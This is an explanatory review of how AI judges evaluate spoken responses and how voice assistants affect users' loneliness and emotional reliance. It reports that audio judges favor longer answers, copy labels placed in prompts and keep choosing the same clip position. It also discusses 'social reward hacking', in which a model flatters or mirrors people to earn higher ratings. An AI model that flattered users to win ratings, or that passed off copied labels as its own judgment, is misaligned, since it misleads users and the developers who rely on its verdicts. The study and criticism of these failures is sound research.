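A judge can be wrong about many pairs of responses and still rank systems well. On the spoken version of Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o-Audio matched the original voter's choice of winner or tie only 55.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.97 with the voters' ranking. Errors on single pairs largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, as long as they don't favor particular models.

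But those voters had read the answers. GPT-4o-Audio ranked equally well when given the original text or a speech-recognition transcript instead of the audio. This shows that an audio model can pick up the words and judge them much as readers do. It is little evidence that the model can predict what listeners prefer, because listeners and readers preferred different answers on nearly half of the San Diego prompts.

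The judge also favored longer answers, despite instructions not to. When voters had called a pair a tie and the two answers differed in length, GPT-4o-Audio chose the longer answer 49.3% of the time and the shorter one 37.9%.

A second test, SpeakBench, depends more on sound. It has 82 spoken requests, such as to count down from ten slowly and then speed up. Four people from the research group and its collaborators made 508 comparisons between 13 systems. The best AI ranking came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using separate prompts for words, expressiveness and speech quality and then a majority vote. That ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking.

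Much of that figure comes from systems that are easy to tell apart. GPT-4o-Audio won 80% of its human comparisons and Moshi won 12%, so any competent judge should rank those two correctly. For the five systems that people ranked third to seventh, the published win rates give a correlation of −0.3 between the judge and people. For example, people ranked a cascade built on Llama 3 seventh, but the judge ranked it third.

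The human ranking of these five systems is also uncertain, because each system was in only about 78 human comparisons. *AudioJudge* shows that a judge can tell strong systems from weak ones, but developers more often need to choose between two of similar quality.

### AI ratings in the San Diego study

Broukhim and colleagues collected AI ratings of the answers that their readers and listeners had judged, ten as text and ten as speech. They first used GPT-4o for text and its audio version for speech, then repeated the analysis with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash. The table shows how closely each judge's average ratings followed people's, and how far those averages exceeded the scores from PRISM's participants, who had held the original conversations.

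| Judge | Correlation with listeners | Correlation with readers | Points above PRISM, audio | Points above PRISM, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.69 | 17.6 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.48 | 10.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash | 0.72 | 0.63 | 17.4 | 3.9 |

All three judges rated responses more favorably than the original users did, especially in audio, although the differences for Gemini and Qwen in text were not statistically significant.

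A correlation of 0.70 is better than it may look, because individual people match the panel's average poorly. The study's reliability figures imply that one listener's ratings should correlate at about 0.52 with the average of nine others, and the average of three listeners at about 0.70. By this rough estimate, each AI judge matched the panel about as well as the average of three listeners would. In text, GPT-4o did about as well as the average of four readers, and Gemini only about as well as one reader.

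However, like the study's reliability figures, these correlations cover all 200 answers together. They don't measure how often a judge and people preferred the same answer in a pair, which is what matters for preference training.

The correlations also don't show that the judges used the sound. Every clip had the same neutral voice, so the clips differed mainly in their words, and the judges might have done as well with only transcripts.

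The follow-up with new voices is weak evidence that this matters. Gemini's correlation with listeners was 0.72 for the original voice and between 0.53 and 0.60 for the other three. Qwen's fell from 0.66 to between 0.43 and 0.63. With only 30 prompts, these drops could be due to chance.

Both judges also gave especially high scores, relative to listeners, to answers in Serena, the voice whose sound listeners liked least. Gemini scored these answers 9.5 points higher than listeners did, compared with 3.5 points higher for the original voice. Qwen's scores were 15.6 points higher than listeners' for Serena and 11.8 points higher for the original voice. The voice may have lowered listeners' opinion of the answers more than it affected the judges' scores.

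### Deciding which pairs need more people

When a judge gave two answers very different scores, people tended to agree more with one another. The link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.40 for listeners and between 0.25 and 0.38 for readers, but it held for all three judges.

Broukhim and colleagues use this to decide how many raters each pair needs, a method they call triage. A project that normally uses three raters per pair can use two when the AI scores differ by more than 9 points in audio or 23 in text. In the San Diego data, a single listener matched the full panel's winner 76% of the time on pairs above the audio cut-off, compared with 60% overall. For readers, the figures were 78% and 61%.

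Dropping from three raters to two saves 33% of the ratings, but only on the pairs that qualify, which were about a fifth of the total. A project with 100 pairs would need 280 ratings instead of 300, a saving of about 7%.

Even that may be optimistic, because the rule is based on how many raters it took to first match the full panel's winner, even if the next rater would have reversed the result. Broukhim and colleagues also report how many raters it took before the winner stopped changing. The average was 2.0 for the clearest text pairs and 2.3 for the clearest audio pairs, so two listeners would often be too few.

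The cut-offs came from the same 100 prompts used to show their benefit, so they need to be tested on new prompts. The cut-offs also depend on the judge, because scores from Gemini and Qwen vary more than those from GPT-4o.

The rule can also work in reverse, sending extra raters to pairs the judge scores almost equally. This makes sense for a test set, but for training data it may waste money, because more ratings won't produce a winner if people are evenly split.

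### Copied labels and fixed positions

An AI judge's verdicts can match people's without relying on the recording. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, looked for such shortcuts in six audio models. To test emotion, they used 240 clips of actors saying one of two neutral sentences with one of eight emotions, so a judge couldn't infer the emotion from the words.

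With only a transcript and details about the speaker, every judge matched the emotion labels about 13% of the time, which is chance. Including a label in the prompt was enough for the judges to reproduce them.

Some evaluation methods, including the one in *Hearing Between the Lines*, give a judge a written description of the sound, which can include an emotion predicted by specialist software. Park and colleagues added predictions from a program that was correct about 80% of the time, and five of the six judges then scored exactly 80%. Accuracy alone would have made the program's skill look like the judges' own.

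The team then supplied a wrong label together with the recording. Accuracy fell to 10% or less for five of the six judges, which had scored between 13% and 47% from the recording alone. Audio Flamingo 3, the best at recognizing emotion, fell from 68% to 38%.

Most judges rejected wrong labels for the language of a clip, so Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label when they can't check it against the audio. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the description included a transcript, which reveals the language. Five judges were right at least 80% of the time with a wrong label and no audio.

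Another test paired the recording with only a label, and it supports the conclusion better. Five of the six judges repeated a wrong language label no more often than chance. For emotion, GPT-Audio repeated the wrong label 45% of the time when the label came after the question, and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions.

The team also played each pair of clips in both orders. One set paired a clean clip with a copy that had noise as loud as the speech. GPT-Audio chose the same position both times in 97% of these pairs, and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking did so in every pair on every task. If a test always plays the new model second, a judge that always picks the second clip will pick the new model every time.

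Gemini 3 Flash did much better and was right 98% of the time on the noisy pairs. On the naturalness pairs, it was right 69% of the time and chose the same position in 42% of them, even though people's average ratings of the two clips were at least a point apart.

These tests joined the two clips into one recording, the format that had worked best in *AudioJudge*. Sending the clips separately reduced how often GPT-Audio chose the same position on the noisy pairs to 61%, but the model still didn't favor the clean clip. In speaker matching, separate clips raised Gemini's rate of choosing the same position from 17% to 100%. Advice about prompting one judge may therefore fail for another judge, or for the same judge on another task.

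### The same words in a different tone

A judge of spoken conversation also has to decide whether a reply suits the way the user spoke. For example, if a user says "My brother is moving in next week," congratulations would suit a cheerful tone and sympathy a weary one.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) built 189 such items for *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* Each item has two recordings of the same words and two replies. The judge receives one recording and picks a reply. If it relies only on the words, it will be right half the time.

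The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time, or 65.3% when prompted to focus on emotion and tone. When given both recordings and asked to match them with the replies, it was right 91.0% of the time. The model could detect the difference in tone but often didn't use it when judging a single recording, as judges normally do.

One possible reason is that the judge favors the wording of one reply and picks that reply for both recordings, which makes it right once and wrong once. Matching removes this problem because each reply has to go with a different recording. The team checked that the replies were similar in quality, but small differences remained.

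Miller and colleagues tested each step separately to locate the errors. In 19% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro chose the wrong reply from the audio, even though it could name the user's emotion and could pick the right reply when told the emotion in writing. GPT-4o more often failed to recognize the emotion. A developer could try making Gemini name the emotion before it judges, but that wouldn't help GPT-4o much.

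Longer conversations were harder. The user becomes frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depends on which of the assistant's mistakes caused the frustration. No judge got more than 55% right when given a single conversation, while five people scored between 88% and 92%. On the single sentences, people's scores ranged from 62% to 100%, so some of those recordings may have been unclear.

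Most of the speech was synthetic. When the team replaced the synthetic single sentences with recordings of people, the judges made a very similar pattern of errors.

### Predicting satisfaction from 100 test items

Developers can also estimate what users will think of a model from its test results. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tested 18 audio models on about 16,000 items from 40 tasks, which took about 1,520 hours of GPU time and $2,400 in fees. They then grouped items that were similar in sound, in meaning and in which models got them right, and kept one from each group. Scores on 50 items correlated at 0.93 with scores on the full set.

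To see whether these scores reflected users' opinions, the team collected 776 ratings from ten-minute voice conversations with seven of the models. Scores on the full test correlated with average satisfaction at 0.85. Because there were only seven models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98.

The team then used the satisfaction ratings to learn a weight for each item. With 100 items, the correlation rose to 0.98, but Gan and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is inflated. They left out one model each time they learned the weights, but calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six they had used. The weighted tests still did better than unweighted ones on the models left out, except with the smallest set of items.

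Users' comments suggest that the tests miss problems with how models speak. The most common complaint was robotic speech (42.8%), followed by stilted flow (18.8%) and wordiness (17.2%). Only 8.7% concerned poor speech recognition. Most test items measure whether answers are correct, so predictions based on them could be too low for a new model that is equally correct but more pleasant to talk to.

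The method works well for quickly checking a new version of a model. It predicts how models will rank but not which of two answers a listener would prefer, so it can't produce preference pairs.

### Which jobs to give a judge

The first version of the San Diego paper recommended AI ratings as "full replacements for human annotations." The latest abstract calls them a "proxy for human annotations," although the introduction still says they can "replace or triage." "Proxy" fits the evidence better, because the study didn't train a model on AI ratings and so couldn't show that they can replace human ones.

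The evidence best supports using AI judges to rank systems, provided the systems differ clearly. A judge's biases matter more when its choices are used for training. A judge that slightly prefers long answers may still rank 13 systems correctly, but a model trained on its choices will drift toward long answers.

Using AI judges to sort pairs is safer, because people still choose the winner and a sorting mistake only slightly reduces accuracy or wastes a little money, though the savings shown so far are small.

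The case for replacing human raters with AI judges is strongest when the voice is the same and only the words differ. Even then, a developer should first check how often the judge picks the same winner as a panel of listeners. For naturalness and tone, the audits give good reason to keep human raters. Newer judges may do better, and developers can easily repeat the tests on them by swapping the order of the clips, putting a wrong label in the prompt, or playing the user's words in another tone. The first two changes should not affect the verdict, but the third should when the new tone calls for a different reply.

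## OpenAI's voice modes and the difference between liking and benefit

A judge could predict listeners' choices perfectly without showing that the voice they choose is good for them. A warm, lively assistant could win every short comparison and still leave some people lonelier, or too ready to believe what it says. OpenAI's voice modes are a useful case because the company described this risk in 2024, helped run a month-long trial of an earlier voice mode, and has published safety scores for the current one.

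### Risks specific to speech

OpenAI warned in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, that audio could make people more likely to treat the model as human. It also warned that a convincing voice could lead people to trust false statements. The experiments by Cohn and colleagues, in which a voice made identical answers seem more accurate, support the second concern.

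Some early testers talked to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts one remark, "This is our last day together." A tester could say that as a joke or out of politeness. OpenAI responded by promising more research.

OpenAI addressed other voice risks more directly. GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice during testing, and OpenAI added measures against voice cloning and copyrighted audio, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024). Laptop Mag's *You might accidentally fall in love with ChatGPT's advanced Voice Mode* mentions another safeguard that stops the model from identifying people by their speech. Software can look for these faults in a single clip, but checking one reply at a time can't measure emotional reliance, because it develops in the user over weeks.

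### A month with text or one of two voices

OpenAI carried out the promised research with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) presents that trial alongside data from ChatGPT's ordinary users.

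The team recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to those who finished. Participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned them to use either text only or Advanced Voice Mode with one of two personalities, created with system prompts. The "engaging" voice was livelier than ChatGPT's default, and the "neutral" voice was more professional and distant.

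Participants were also randomly assigned a type of conversation. Some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Others got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. The study was completed by 981 people, about 327 for each of the three versions.

The trial had four main outcomes, each an average of answers to a standard questionnaire:

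| Outcome | Scale | Starting value measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | Before the trial |
| Socializing with other people | 0–5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | After one week |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1–5 | After one week |

Because the team first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, the trial would miss any change in the first few days.

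In its first published results, the team adjusted for how long people had used the chatbot and found that people with either voice were less lonely, less dependent on the chatbot and less prone to problematic use than people with text. However, heavy use of the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than heavy use of text.

The revised paper by Fang and colleagues replaces these claims. It reports no significant effect of text, neutral voice or engaging voice, but worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever version they had.

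Adjusting for time is risky because the voice can affect how long people talk. Suppose a charming voice keeps ordinary users talking for 20 minutes a day, while only very lonely people talk to a dull voice for that long. Among the 20-minute users, those with the charming voice will be less lonely even if neither voice has changed anyone. If a voice hurts people by keeping them talking, the adjustment can also hide that harm, because it compares people who talked for the same amount of time. This may matter here, because the engaging voice with no set subject was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

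The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the voices had no effect. By a rough calculation, a trial with 327 people per version could reliably detect differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. A smaller effect could still matter in a product that many millions of people use.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes doesn't show that heavy use caused them either, since people chose how much to talk. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users socialized less and became more dependent over the month, but a breakup or a move to a new city could lead to both changes and to more chatbot use. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socializing less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

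More than 60% of recruits didn't finish, so the final groups may have differed for reasons other than chance. Nearly 70% of those who finished had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and most did little more than the required minimum. People in the voice groups could also type.

The comparison between text and voice is also confounded because the groups got different words as well as different modalities. The text version seems to have kept ChatGPT's usual personality, and its replies contained more emotional cues, such as personal questions and pet names, than even the engaging voice's replies did. The San Diego experiment, by contrast, kept the words the same.

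The trial is also limited evidence about current assistants because Advanced Voice Mode still took turns. A month with a full-duplex model might have better or worse results.

### Who chooses to talk

Phang and colleagues used a language model to look for 25 kinds of emotional cue in about 399,000 conversations from late 2024 on the public platform. Most kinds appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones.

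The trial, which randomly assigned some users a voice, gave mixed evidence on whether speaking makes people emotional. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but users didn't respond with more of their own. Much of the difference on the platform probably comes from who chooses voice and what they want to talk about. ChatGPT's older cascaded voice mode also triggered slightly more cues than Advanced Voice Mode. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a more human voice draws out more emotion, although many users were still getting used to the newer mode.

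Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice, most rarely or never showed any given emotional cue, while a small group showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users can hide harm to the small group. Preference data can hide it too, because one person's vote counts the same whether they talk to the assistant for a minute or for hours.

### Later trials

No later trial seems to have repeated the month-long comparison of text and voice. *Future You* (2025) comes closest in subject. In it, people talked to an AI version of their future self through text, voice or an animated avatar. Hope rose by 0.33 to 0.37 points in all three groups, and after adjustment for starting scores, the groups did not differ significantly in hope, emotion or motivation. That agrees with the revised MIT–OpenAI result, but judging by the statistics, each group had only about two dozen people,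 too few to detect a modest difference.

In another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games every day for 21 days. Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

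A chatbot also did little to ease students' loneliness in a trial reported in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). First-year students who texted another student became less lonely, while a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend did no better than writing a journal. In an observational study by Folk and Dunn, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and those who used them more felt more isolated four months later. If the influence runs both ways, a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects.

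### Liking fades while wanting grows

The most informative trial on liking and benefit varied how a model behaved rather than how it sounded. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B by adjusting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. The coldest was formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

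In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions. Over the month, the warm versions scored no higher for helpfulness.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, people reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the rise was steeper with warm versions. Those who had talked to a warm version also finished about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship. Yet warmth made no detectable difference to their emotional health, and the estimate rules out an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

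Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used to train AI overstate how much people will later approve of the resulting behavior. Their results support this, but the preference for warm versions never reversed. After a month, people still found them slightly more engaging, so a developer who chose warmth would not be going against users' lasting opinion. The 23% of participants who came to want the model more while liking it less are a clearer cause for concern. The trial suggests that one extra person would follow this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one.

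Long-term preference is also a problematic measure, because using an assistant can change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) went back to the MIT–OpenAI trial and found that daily conversations had shifted people's preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. In two shorter experiments, people spent five minutes typing with either an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience. Afterward, 70% of those paired with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those paired with a stranger.

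Some of this may be people learning sensibly from experience. People who had wanted a human found the stranger less supportive than they expected, while people who tried the AI found it more supportive. But a user's continued preference for a product after a month of use is not independent evidence that it has done them good.

The same experiments show that a rating may depend little on the response. People rated the AI above the stranger on all measures only if they had asked for an AI, even though an AI judge found the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for one. People who have chosen a voice assistant may likewise rate it higher than others would.

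### What OpenAI tested in GPT-Live-1

GPT-Live-1 decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. According to OpenAI, it says "mhmm" and "yeah" to let people know it is following along. At launch, it used GPT-5.5 as its background model and could keep the conversation going while it waited for a result.

For the launch, people compared GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. They strongly preferred the new model overall and for its turn-taking, handling of interruptions, flow and naturalness. OpenAI's announcement gives no percentages. The conversations were about as long as a single session in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where warmth appealed most in the first session.

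According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safeguards also check what the user and the model say as they speak. The system can steer or interrupt a response, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support as text or, when the risk is higher, end the call. Parents can decide whether a teenager may use voice.

OpenAI also wrote new safety tests for voice. One set uses recordings from users who agreed to share them, and the other uses synthetic speech based on OpenAI's safety policies. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 is best:

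| Subject | Real prompts, Advanced Voice | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, Advanced Voice | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Emotional reliance is the only subject, including those not shown here, on which GPT-Live-1 did worse than Advanced Voice Mode with real prompts. The drop is not statistically significant, but OpenAI had built this set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode handled badly, which should have favored the new model. GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users, scored 0.78 on the same test, no better than the small model it replaced.

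The gain on synthetic prompts suggests that training taught the model to handle clear-cut cases. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have a longer history, and include users who keep pushing for an unsafe reply. Emotional reliance probably shows up over many ordinary exchanges rather than in one alarming request.

These scores also measure the model's behavior, not the user's state. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes how the emotional reliance score worked when the company introduced it for GPT-5. Another language model checked whether replies broke OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment. If the voice score works the same way, a model could score perfectly while some of its users grow dependent on it. It is also unclear how much the voice affects the results of the test with real prompts, because OpenAI describes transcribing the recordings before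 generating responses.

Testers hired to find weaknesses also tested emotional reliance, without the live safeguards, and OpenAI made it a priority for further work. The company says later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust. It reports no test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. This is a notable gap because the model's agreeable sounds are part of its appeal.

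### Useful or only likable?

The case for natural speech rests on its uses, and OpenAI mentions hands-free help, language practice and live translation. A model that waits through a pause is also easier to use for someone who speaks slowly or is searching for a word in a second language. Preference is good evidence here, since users know best whether the assistant cut them off.

Voice might also help isolated people. In *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, older adults' average loneliness score fell from 2.20 to 1.98 after four weeks with an Alexa device. But the study had no comparison group without the device, so the fall may have had other causes.

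The opposing view is that ratings reward warmth and human mannerisms regardless of their effect. Phang and colleagues call this danger "social reward hacking," in which a model learns to flatter or mirror people because doing so earns higher ratings. The reviewer in Engadget's *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice* noticed that ChatGPT says "mhmm" as if thinking and stutters mid-sentence. The reviewer often chose it over Google's assistant because it sounded more natural. ChatGPT had also given the better answer to a factual question, but the reviewer did not cite that as the reason.

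Both views can be right because they mostly concern different features. Waiting through pauses helps people finish what they want to say, while a fake stutter doesn't help them. "Mhmm" assures a speaker that the assistant is still listening, but it may also suggest understanding that the model doesn't have. The launch comparison tested all these features at once, together with a stronger model in the background, so it can't show which of them people liked or which benefited them.

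### Measuring more than preference

To separate the two views, a developer could keep the words and the background model the same, switch one feature on or off at random, and follow people for at least a month. The views predict different results:

| Measurement | If the feature is useful | If it is only likable |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | More | No change |
| Deliberate errors that users notice | No fewer | Fewer |
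| Ratings after a month | Close to the first day's | Lower |
| Loneliness, dependence and time with other people | The same or better | The same or worse |

Task results matter because people, like the callers in the Speech Agent Arena, can't always tell whether an assistant has done its job. Having the assistant make deliberate errors would test whether a natural voice makes people trust it too much. A comparison group without the assistant would show whether it contributed to changes in loneliness, and separate results for the heaviest users would show any harm that doesn't appear in the average.

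Studies should treat time spent talking as an outcome rather than control for it. More use could mean that an assistant is useful or that people find it hard to stop. Randomly limiting some people's daily minutes would help show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use the assistant more.

Behavior can also reveal more than what people say. At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Participants were about twice as likely to do so after a month of conversations as after a single one, though the two groups came from separate trials.

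OpenAI has said it will monitor emotional reliance among GPT-Live's users over the longer term. Those users chose to talk, so the results will have the same weakness as the earlier platform data. Giving people access in random order during the rollout would have allowed a fair comparison with little extra effort.

Measurements like these are hard to use in preference training because they arrive weeks later and describe a person rather than a reply. They are better suited to choosing between finished versions of a model. An easier way to improve the preference pairs would be to ask raters about helpfulness separately from enjoyment. The San Diego listeners often mentioned help in their reasons, but nobody asked them to score it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions scored higher on engagement but not on helpfulness.
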